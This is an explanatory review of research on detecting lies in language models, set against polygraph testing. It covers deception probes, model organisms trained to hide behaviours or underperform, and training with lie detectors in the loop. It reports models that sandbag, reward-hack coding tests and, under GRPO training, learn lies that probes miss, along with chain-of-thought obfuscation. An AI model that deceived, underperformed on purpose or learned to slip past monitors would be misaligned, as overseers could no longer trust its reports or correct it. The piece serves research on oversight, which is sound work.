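In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA and calls the tests "more theater than fact". He is wary of how certain their results can seem. The tests may still deter leaks, which is the best argument for conducting them so publicly, but they could also deter officials from legitimate conversations with reporters.

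### Supervising offenders in England and Wales

Probation services in England and Wales use the polygraph on convicted offenders. A 2007 law let the government make testing a condition of release for serious sexual offenders, and laws passed in 2021 extended this to terrorist offenders and some domestic abusers. Examiners ask whether the person has kept to the conditions of release, such as avoiding contact with children.

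Of all the current uses, this one relies most openly on admissions. An offender who discloses a breach or refuses the test can be sent back to prison. A failed test is not enough by itself, but it can lead to closer supervision. Prosecutors may not use the physiological responses, or what the offender says during the session, as evidence in a criminal trial of that person.

Polygraph testing is also easier to justify here than in screening for spies, because breaches of release conditions are far more common than espionage. In a pilot before the national scheme, sexual offenders who took polygraphs disclosed more information relevant to their risk than those who did not. But the researchers did not assign offenders to the two groups at random or compare the polygraph with a fake machine. The pilot therefore supports using the polygraph to prompt disclosures, but gives probation officers little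 reason to be less vigilant when someone passes.

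## Deception probes tested on models known to be lying

Deception probes are easier to test than polygraphs because researchers can produce labelled lies on demand, and early results were very good. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built probes for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, compared with a median of 0.86 for polygraphs in the laboratory. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

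Apollo trained its probe on simple statements of fact, which the model processed under instructions to be honest or deceptive. As *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes, Apollo then tested the probe on scenarios in which the model deceived people spontaneously, for example about insider trading. The probe seemed to have learned something that different lies have in common. *Caught in the Act* reported probes that were more than 90% accurate on some smaller models.

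Cooney and colleagues tried to replicate Apollo's work and could match its results only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. Apollo scored each response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should have been based on the average scores of ordinary responses. The code instead based it on individual token scores pooled from all the responses. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in one test from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

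A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the strict thresholds needed to monitor a mostly honest model, because AUROC gives equal weight to lenient thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something, but at one that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

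### Lie, role-play, reflex or changed belief

Volunteers who take the ring in a mock-crime study know that they took it, but a researcher who tells a model to say something false does not know whether the model believes it is false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued that researchers did not yet have the clearly labelled examples they needed to test a detector. All three worked at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai had also co-authored the Apollo study.

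Smith and colleagues were mainly interested in strategic deception, in which an AI tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. They describe three other explanations for an apparent lie.

Behaviour that looks deceptive could be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without any idea of what they believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside. We could test whether the dog is doing anything cleverer by seeing if it changes its approach when its owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no aim of misleading her. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities. Because it was penalised for mentioning nationality, it described the other applicants more critically.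 It may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may only have learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities.

The model could also be playing a role. In a scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance that the test was designed to elicit, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as if it were writing a story. When researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If Gemini saw the scene as fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience. But the researchers' question may have prompted Gemini to consider whether the scene was realistic,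 so its answer doesn't prove that it saw the scene as fiction earlier.

Finally, the prompt could have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. The effect disappeared when they instead told it to pretend to be Qwen. A researcher who knows that the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" as a lie, but the model may have been sincere.

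These mistakes can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If a model sincerely believes a false statement, a good lie detector should not flag it, but the test will count this as a miss. A detector that only recognises role-play could score very well if most of the labelled lies are role-play.

One response is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever the model's intention. Most of the studies below do roughly this. This approach makes examples easier to collect, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues hope that AI agents will provide better evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. They argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies will catch strategic ones.

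### How to check what a model believes

Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to meet these objections. In their first set of tests, they prompted 31 models to lie about trivia. They first asked each question under a neutral prompt and kept it only if the model answered correctly, which suggested that the model knew the answer. The model then answered once under a prompt encouraging honesty and once under a prompt encouraging lying. The lying prompts included direct instructions, pressure and role-play, and half of them also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged. The researchers used 64 prompts of each kind, and the evaluation set contained about 5,000 responses. They accept that role-play prompts may have changed some models' beliefs, so they use these tests mainly to compare detectors.

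The second set of tests used 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour so that detectors can be tested on it. All 13 were built from two closely related versions of Qwen, and together they had seven hidden behaviours. These included assuming that the user was a woman while denying knowledge of the user's gender, deliberately making mistakes on maths questions in English, and inventing citations about AI safety.

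To build a model organism, the researchers wrote a prompt that described the secret behaviour and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, along with ordinary trivia. Another AI model edited the responses to make them more consistent. The researchers then removed the prompt and trained the model on the edited responses, so that it would behave the same way without being told to.

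The Qwen models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Cooney and colleagues discarded any response in which the reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. But training had covered the reasoning too, so a model might have learned to write the right words without holding the belief. The researchers therefore gave some of the model organisms new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question didn't ask about it. For example, the French for "I went to the bakery" uses "allé" if the speaker is a man and "allée" if the speaker is a woman. The model organism that believed the user was a woman chose the feminine form and cited her gender in its reasoning.

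The two versions of Qwen showed the intended belief about gender in 60% and 78% of these new tasks. Even a perfect model organism would not reach 100%, because a model can answer many of the questions without using its belief. The maths model organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of their new tasks. These results are good evidence of a belief that goes beyond a fixed reply, but the researchers report no such test for the other four behaviours.

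The evidence that earlier model organisms were lying was weaker. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of them and found that their developers had often checked only whether the model behaved as intended. One model that was meant to believe the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for many of these model organisms, also falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers when asked about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, compared with at most 2.5% for the Qwen models. Some detectors that seemed to miss lies in earlier tests may therefore have been correct, because the model didn't believe its statements were false.

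### Told to lie and trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. Three of them do not judge the model's written reasoning:

- Apollo's probe averages its score over the response.
- The Did-You-Lie probe uses the model's activations as it answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied. Unlike earlier follow-up probes, it also learned from answers to that question.
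- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".

The researchers trained a separate probe for each model and tested it only on that model. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

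| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These are medians, and the "told to lie" columns refer to the Qwen models used to build the model organisms. On models trained to lie, Apollo's probe was only slightly more accurate than chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers. The threshold that suited ordinary chat didn't suit these models. A better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but an auditor would need labelled examples of the lies they were looking for to find it.

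The probes failed for different reasons. When the researchers told a Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret, with no special training, the balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe was still 0.50, no better than chance. That probe couldn't detect this kind of lie, whether or not training had produced it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so training the model to lie probably made this probe less accurate.

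The fourth detector, a separate AI model that read the reasoning as well as the answer, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the model organisms. But the researchers had kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so every lie in the sample came with written evidence that the detector could use. Polygraph field studies that rely on confessions have a similar selection problem.

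This problem is hard to avoid because researchers can prove that a model is lying only by detecting the lie in some other way, so their tests tend to leave out the lies that are hardest to detect. That could make any of the detectors look better than it is. Mistaken labels would make them look worse, since even a perfect detector would seem to make errors. The two biases make the exact figures uncertain, but they don't easily explain why the same probes did so much better on prompted lies. However, all 13 model organisms came from similar models and the same training method, so lies that emerge in some other way could be easier or harder to catch.

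### Kinds of lie the detector has not seen

A study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a similar weakness in detectors that were not probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings designed to make models lie. In one, a chess program believed it would be deleted if it played too well. In another, the researchers put a star next to a wrong answer after showing the model examples in which the star marked the right one. The model often chose the starred answer and then gave an explanation unrelated to the star.

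Training raised the detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it was trained on. On new kinds, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. A detector trained on one false claim of inability worked well on chess-playing models that underperformed, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like and transferred to settings that looked similar.

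Unreliable labels may explain part of this. Hopkins and colleagues first labeled examples using signals such as a change of answer under pressure. When OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Models sometimes change an answer at random, which the original method could count as a lie. A model's explanation for a starred answer might not be a lie either, if the model has no access to its real reason for choosing it.

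Larger models could often recognise the lies without any special training. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a transcript contained a lie. GPT-5 had supplied the labels, so this score partly measures how well one language model can predict another's judgement. A human annotator checked ten or fewer cases of each kind of lie and agreed with GPT-5 on 60% to 100% of them, depending on the kind. In some settings, the lying model's instructions also explicitly told it to lie.

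Activation probes have also performed poorly on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probes were near chance on most of its seven datasets. The hardest dataset contains questions about dangerous subjects, and nearly all its lies are false denials of knowledge. One probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on it, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

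Moustafa and colleagues found the same reversal in another model. Their ordinary probes averaged between 0.41 and 0.48 across four of the datasets, while probes trained on part of each dataset averaged 0.93 on the rest. The activations therefore contain information that separates the lies from the honest answers, but probes trained on other lies do not detect it. That information may not concern lying, since a probe trained within a dataset can use any difference between the two groups. Some of the labels are also doubtful. When Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check one of the datasets, it disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels.

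The obvious remedy is to train a probe on many kinds of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives the best evidence that this can work. Its probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and one fell to about 0.28 on other kinds. But a probe trained on every kind did well on all of them, so a single detector can cover several kinds of lie if it has examples of each. The evidence is less clear on how much variety helps with unfamiliar lies. Al Zami and colleagues found that Llama probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.73 on the others, while those trained on five datasets averaged 0.85 on the one left out. But Hopkins and colleagues found that training detectors on a combination of different kinds of lie did not help them detect new kinds.

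### Clues in the text

A probe can score well by picking up clues in the wording of a prompt or response. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the probe may have learned to recognise a fiction game, because every prompt for a lie began by proposing one, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions.

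Several studies have tested probes after removing such clues, or after making them the same for lies and honest answers:

| Study | What the probe looked for | AUROC with clues | AUROC without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* | Deliberate underperformance | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* | Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) | False answers (probe trained on instructed deception) | 0.86 | 0.44 |
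| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* | False answers (probe trained on role-play) | 0.94 | 0.82 |

To get its figures without clues, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* trained model organisms that never mentioned what they were doing. It also filtered revealing text, such as instructions and reasoning, out of ordinary responses, which lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested two of Apollo's probes on Llama 3.3 70B. At first, each answer appeared with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the prompt had given the model a false persona. The paper then placed true and false answers under the same persona prompt. One probe fell below chance, but the other remained fairly accurate, so prompt clues don't explain all of Apollo's success.

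Probes for other kinds of misconduct have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most telling words.

Al Zami and colleagues devised a stricter test. They took 190 responses in which Llama had written exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest, so the wording could not distinguish them. They built a detector by giving the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, adding the same denial after each one. The detector measured the difference in activations between the two cases. Like the concealed information test, this method tests whether the subject has the knowledge.

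The detector had an AUROC of 0.79 on the identical sentences, and an ordinary probe did about as well. But the lies and honest denials still answered different questions, which alone could partly separate them. To allow for this, the researchers scored the responses along 1,000 random directions in the model's activations. The range covering 95% of the resulting AUROCs extended up to 0.73. Their detector also beat the random directions on Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies. This is some of the better evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the words do not, but the signal was modest and did not appear in every model.

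### More capable models

More capable models might be easier to catch lying, since a model with a clearer grasp of the truth may also have a clearer internal record of departing from it. Cooney and colleagues found some support for this among the models they told to lie, which ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on the more capable models. The rank correlations between detector accuracy and a general capability index were between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

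The trend has large exceptions. Apollo's probe had the same balanced accuracy, 0.84, on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the comparison, as on Llama 3.3 70B, which was near the bottom. The judge that reads reasoning improved from 0.53 on Llama to 0.98 on Kimi. But its four lowest scores were all on Llama and older Gemma models, which do not normally write out their reasoning before they answer, so some of its improvement probably comes from having more reasoning to read. More capable models may also lie more consistently when instructed to, which would make the labels more accurate and any detector look better.

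The correlation is still reasonable evidence that prompted lies become easier to detect as models improve. It can't show whether the same is true of trained lies, because all the model organisms came from two models of the same size.

Capable models can also act as detectors. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes trying hundreds of detector variants on more than 30 datasets in Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection contest. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the leading entries used active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript. Their own detector, which only reads activations, had an average AUROC of 0.66 on the eight datasets they could test and would have finished 16th out of 30. A conventional probe scored 0.78 and would have finished fifth.

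Hopkins and colleagues also found that larger models were generally better at recognising lies. Models did better when asked about another AI's transcript than about their own conduct. That may be because a model playing a role stays in character under direct questioning. Self-assessment also depends on the model's cooperation, and a model that wanted to hide something could lie about its own conduct too. A probe would be more useful against such a model, provided it still worked once the model had a reason to evade it. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models to beat a detector, but they consider doing so an important next step.

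## Training a model with a lie detector in the loop

Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, studied whether a model becomes honest when a lie detector influences its training, or learns to tell lies that the detector misses.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which response is better, and people sometimes prefer a convincing lie. A reviewer who can't check whether a model fixed a program may reward a false claim that it did. More careful reviewing would help, but Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, says that checking one coding agent's transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars. SOLiD uses a deception probe to choose which responses to check in detail. A company could also make a lie detector part of training almost by accident, if it gave its reviewers a "deception alarm" and trained a model on their ratings.

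### The SOLiD pipeline

The experiments used DolusChat, the set of 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers described earlier. The pipeline has five steps:

1. An expensive reviewer, who can recognise lies, labels 5% of the pairs. The researchers train the probe on these labels and choose its threshold.
2. The probe scores the responses in another 90% of the pairs. Flagged responses go to the expensive reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap reviewer who can't recognise lies and tends to prefer them.
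3. The model trains briefly on the responses that the reviewers preferred. This produces the reference model.
4. A preference-learning algorithm trains the reference model further on the reviewers' choices.
5. The researchers give the finished model questions from the remaining 5% of the pairs, and GPT-4o judges whether its answers are deceptive.

The probe therefore affects training only through the reviewers' choices. No real reviewers took part. Cundy and Gleave simulated them by giving each kind of response a fixed reward:

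| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the probe misses | 2 |
| Truthful response | 1 |
| Lie that the probe flags | −1 |

A standard formula turns these rewards into choices:

chance of preferring the lie = e^(reward for the lie) / (e^(reward for the lie) + e^(reward for the truth))

For an undetected lie, the formula gives e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. For a detected lie, it gives e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e¹), or about 12%, but the paper reports 5%. The formula gives 5% when the rewards differ by 3, which is the gap between an undetected lie and a detected one, so the paper's figure may come from comparing the wrong two rewards. The correct figure is almost certainly 12%. FAR.AI's own summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), says that reviewers preferred the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time, and *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives 12% for the same rewards.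 The mistake has little effect on the main results, but it changes one comparison below.

### When honesty should pay

Suppose that the probe catches a random share t of lies, and the model has no way to influence which ones. Lying would then earn −1 with probability t and 2 the rest of the time:

average reward for lying = −t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

Cundy and Gleave give the general form of this equation in an appendix. The truth always earns 1, so honesty would earn more than lying on average once t exceeded one third. This break-even point is not in their paper, and it assumes that detectors miss lies at random, which real ones don't. The reviewers would favour the truth in most comparisons at a similar threshold, once t exceeded about 38%.

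The experiments produced a very different result. One of the two algorithms, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), learns from the model's own attempts. Models trained with it lied in over 85% of their responses until the probe's true positive rate reached roughly 0.7 to 0.75. In an appendix to the paper, the turning point is nearer 0.6, so its exact position is uncertain, but all these figures are far above one third. At a true positive rate of 0.7, random lying would earn an average of −0.1, much less than telling the truth, so the probe must have missed the models' lies much more than 30% of the time.

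### How training finds the lies a detector misses

GRPO uses the reviewers' choices indirectly. The researchers first use those choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly the reviewers would rate a response. The chatbot then writes eight responses to each question, and the reward model scores them. GRPO makes the responses that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

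Suppose that seven of the eight responses are truthful and one is a lie, and that the reward model has learned the intended rewards perfectly. If the probe catches the lie, the lie gets a reward of −1 against an average of 0.75, and training makes lies like it rarer. If the probe misses it, the lie gets 2 against an average of 1.125, and training makes lies like it more common and truthful answers less common. Some of the lies the model writes in the next round may score even better.

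As long as some lies get past the probe, an undetected lie always earns the highest reward, however high the true positive rate is. Whether the model becomes honest depends on whether training can steer it towards the lies the probe misses. The probe's average performance on lies told before training can therefore be a poor guide to what it will catch afterwards.

A more sensitive probe makes that discovery harder. There were 58,500 pairs for preference learning. A true positive rate of 57% would leave about 25,000 undetected lies among them, while 95% would leave about 2,900. With so few examples, the reward model may not learn what distinguishes the lies that reviewers like from the lies that they reject. It would then treat all lies much the same, and since most of them score badly, the truth would win. Models trained under these two conditions differed enormously:

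| Algorithm | Probe's true positive rate | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

These figures come from 100 test questions for each model. Before this training, the Llama model lied in about 22% of its responses. Many of those lies were very innocuous or came in scenarios where the context said someone was forcing the assistant to lie. Training with the sensitive probe seems to have made the model more honest.

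Cundy and Gleave tested their explanation with a more capable reward model, trained on the exact rewards instead of the reviewers' noisy choices. The chatbot then needed a more sensitive probe before it became honest, as the explanation predicts. But the explanation is incomplete. When the probe's true positive rate rose from 70% to 88%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised fell only from about 55% to 35%, while the chatbot's rate of lying fell from about 90% to 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest change in the reward model could by itself cause such a large change in behaviour. A chatbot may need to find only one kind of lie that reliably goes undetected, which it can then use for almost every question.

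### Detectors that make random mistakes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested more directly whether the pattern of a detector's mistakes matters as well as their number. They trained a small Qwen model on coding problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. In different runs, the model lost reward when a probe, an AI judge or an artificial monitor flagged its answer for cheating. The artificial monitor started with the correct verdicts and reversed some at random, so its mistakes followed no pattern that the model could learn.

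Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The model's behaviour also roughly followed the average rewards. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The experiment concerned cheating on coding tasks, and the penalty was part of the reward, so the exact figures do not carry over to SOLiD. But the experiment is good evidence that the break-even calculation fails mainly because real detectors make predictable mistakes.

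Random spot checks have the same advantage as the artificial monitor, because a model can't learn which responses a reviewer will check. Cundy and Gleave compared the costs of SOLiD and spot checks. In their main setting, half of the 120,000 responses are lies. A probe with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would require about 54,600 expensive reviews, including those needed to train the probe. The same number of random reviews would cover 45% of the responses, above the break-even point of one third. In this setting, spot checks would cost no more than SOLiD and be harder to evade.

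The comparison changes when lies are rarer. Suppose 10% of responses are lies, and the developer trains a rougher probe on only 300 of them. SOLiD would then need about 18,000 reviews. The same number of random checks would cover only 15% of responses, and the average reward for lying would be about 1.5, so the model would still benefit from lying. With SOLiD, the average reward would be −0.4 if the model did not learn to evade the probe. SOLiD therefore saves the most money when lies are uncommon, but the developer has to accept the risk of evasion.

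SOLiD-Defer, which rejects every flagged response without review, would save another 48,600 reviews in the main setting. Its early results were similar to SOLiD's when the true positive rate was between 50% and 90%. Above 90%, lying appeared to increase again, although this was largely due to one model. A threshold that sensitive flags more honest answers by mistake. SOLiD's expensive reviewer would correct these mistakes, but SOLiD-Defer rejects the honest answers, which gives the reward model extra information about what triggers the probe, as well as about lying.

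### Learning from fixed examples

The other algorithm in the experiments, direct preference optimization (DPO), is off-policy, so it trains only on the original pairs. It makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their responses at realistic true positive rates. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that they lied in at most 65% of responses, even with insensitive probes, and on average half as often as models trained with GRPO.

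The likely reason is that DPO gives the model much less information about the probe. A model trained with GRPO can try eight answers to one question and learn which of them score best. With DPO, it sees one lie and one truth, which differ in many ways, and learns only which of the two a reviewer preferred. It is hard to work out from this why some lies succeed. (The polygraph volunteers who practised with their own charts had a similar advantage over those who only read about the test.)

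A DPO model can still learn how often reviewers prefer lies overall. If it lied at that rate, its lying would fall steadily from 73% with a useless probe to 12% with a perfect one. Cundy and Gleave's line for this prediction ends at 5% instead, because of the mistake described above. At a true positive rate of 82%, the corrected line predicts about 23% and theirs predicts 17%. The actual DPO model lied 15% of the time. By either estimate, it lied about as often as the reviewers' choices would suggest, or less, and it showed little sign of exploiting the probe.

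DPO is safer because the model doesn't explore during training. But exploration is also why on-policy methods such as GRPO usually produce better models, so a developer who gives it up to protect the probe may also give up some of the model's ability.

### The KL penalty

GRPO normally includes a penalty that discourages the model from moving too far from a reference model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for different responses differ. Training then maximises:

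reward − β × KL

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the reference model seldom lied, so the penalty kept the chatbot close to an honest starting point.

An idealised calculation shows how much β can matter. If training found the best possible balance between reward and penalty, it would multiply the reference model's odds of one response against another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth. Suppose that the reference model tells an undetected lie once for every 99 truthful answers:

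| β | Odds of lying multiplied by | Share of undetected lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7 | 7% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |

These are not predictions, because the real reward model was imperfect and GRPO rescales rewards within each group. But the experiments showed a similar pattern. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that, at a true positive rate of about 68%, raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced lying from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. When β was very small, the models also became repetitive and began nearly every answer with the same kind of evasive phrase.

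When the probe caught about 91% of lies, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model then had too few undetected lies to learn from, so the chatbot had little to gain by moving away from the reference model. β also had little effect on DPO models.

The KL penalty can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has. If the reference model often lied, a strong penalty would tend to preserve the lying. Developers also have reasons to keep the penalty weak, because it limits what a model can learn. Cundy and Gleave note that training for reasoning models has used weaker and weaker KL penalties, so it may be hard to use a strong one in the most advanced systems.

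### How far the results apply

All of the SOLiD results in the 2025 paper come from DolusChat, so the probe trains on the same kinds of lie that it later has to catch. Probes often fail on unfamiliar lies. A developer who measures a true positive rate of 95% on familiar examples could therefore be training with a probe that is much less sensitive than that.

In another simplification, the simulated reviewers respond only to whether an answer is true and whether the probe flagged it, while real reviewers also care about how useful or well written it is. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that this removes one of the main reasons to employ cheap reviewers, who are good at judging the quality of honest answers. Real reviewers might also like some lies much more than others. The rewards of 2, 1 and −1 are assumptions, and changing them would move the break-even point.

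The lowest rates of lying are also hard to measure precisely. GPT-4o, the judge, disagreed with human judges on 9% of responses, which is about as large as a lying rate of 8%. That disagreement is too small to explain the difference between 8% and 93%, but we can't tell whether the most honest models lied occasionally or almost never.

The models had between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the results varied too much across sizes to show a clear trend. Later work extended the experiments to 405 billion parameters. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, but a larger reward model might also need fewer examples to learn which lies the probe misses.

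### The case against training on a detector

Many AI safety researchers think developers should never train a model against a detector they rely on. In the best-known version of this rule, *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model on its final output, and never on the technique they use to find out how it produced that output. He also quotes a 2022 warning from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

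Training can destroy the detector's value as evidence. In DolusChat, half of the responses are lies. If a probe with a true positive rate of 57% almost never flags honest answers, about 30% of the responses that pass it are lies, so a pass is mildly reassuring. After GRPO training with such a probe, 93% of the model's responses were lies, and nearly all of those lies passed. A pass would then be almost no evidence of honesty. A developer who looked only at the probe would see fewer flagged responses and might conclude that training had worked.

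*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) distinguishes training against a detector from using it only for a final check. Suppose 10 of 100 ways of training a model would produce one with good aims, and a test passes 90% of the good models and fails 90% of the bad ones. If the developer uses the test only at the end, 9 good models and 9 bad ones will pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and passing is easy to learn, all 100 will pass, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being good, the same as without the test.

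MacDermott compares this to testing whether people speak French by asking them to translate a sentence. A stranger who can do it on the spot probably speaks French. But if a poster has advertised the sentence in advance, with a large prize for translating it, anyone can look up the translation.

The 10% figure depends on the assumption that passing the test is much easier than becoming good. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that this is sometimes false, since a sensitive probe or a strong KL penalty led to mostly honest models. So the rule is too absolute as a claim about how training will change a model's behaviour, but it is stronger as a warning about evidence, because a developer who has trained with a detector can't use the same detector to tell whether the model became honest or only learned to pass.

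Cundy and Gleave largely accept the objection. They write that optimizing against monitoring metrics generally seems unwise, and that SOLiD does not remove the incentive to lie. But they expect developers to adopt similar methods to save money, and think it is better to learn in public when these methods fail. They recommend four safeguards:

- Use a probe that catches more than 90% of lies of the relevant kind.
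- Prefer algorithms such as DPO that involve less exploration.
- Keep the model close to an honest reference model.
- Check the result with a separate detector that had no role in the labelling.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* says that SOLiD avoids models hiding from the probe because the probe only affects the labels and doesn't directly penalize the model during reinforcement learning. The 2025 results show that this protection is limited. SOLiD's probe reads the original model's activations, so training can't change how the probe responds to a given text. But the chatbot can still learn to evade the probe by writing different text, and it did so when the probe was weak.

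Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, reaches a similar conclusion about a hypothetical AI more like a human brain. He agrees the rule is right for today's language models, but thinks it might be safer if rewards could not directly alter the part of the system that the detector reads. In a later correction, he adds that such a system could still deceive in a way the detector misses, by chance, and then learn to repeat it. Training with GRPO can produce undetected lies in much the same way.

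Developers have found it difficult to keep detectors separate from training. In 2025 OpenAI found that penalising reasoning that a monitor flagged could teach a model to stop revealing its misbehaviour in its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* later found that reasoning can become less revealing even when developers train only on outputs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the system that supervised their training.

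In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) objects to treating the rule against training on model internals as a taboo. He argues that all alignment training rewards some imperfect sign of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason why developers may use a model's outputs for this but not its activations. He also doubts there is much to protect yet, since he does not trust any existing lie detector. In a comment on the post, Bronson Schoen replies that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's reasoning and activations for hidden misbehaviour, but one who trains on activations may have nothing left to check.

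### Keeping a detector in reserve

A held-out detector is one that developers keep out of training so they can use it to check the result. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some signs of good behaviour are more useful in training and others when held out. Schoen and Nanda disagree, in part, about whether a developer who trains with one probe will have anything suitable to hold out.

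How well a held-out detector works after training depends on whether it misses the same lies as the training detector. Suppose each catches 80% of ordinary lies, so the training detector misses 200 out of 1,000. The held-out detector should catch about 160 of those if its mistakes are unrelated, but it may catch none if both detectors rely on the same clue. After training, nearly all of the model's lies could be ones the training detector misses, so the held-out detector's accuracy on ordinary lies would not show how well it catches them.

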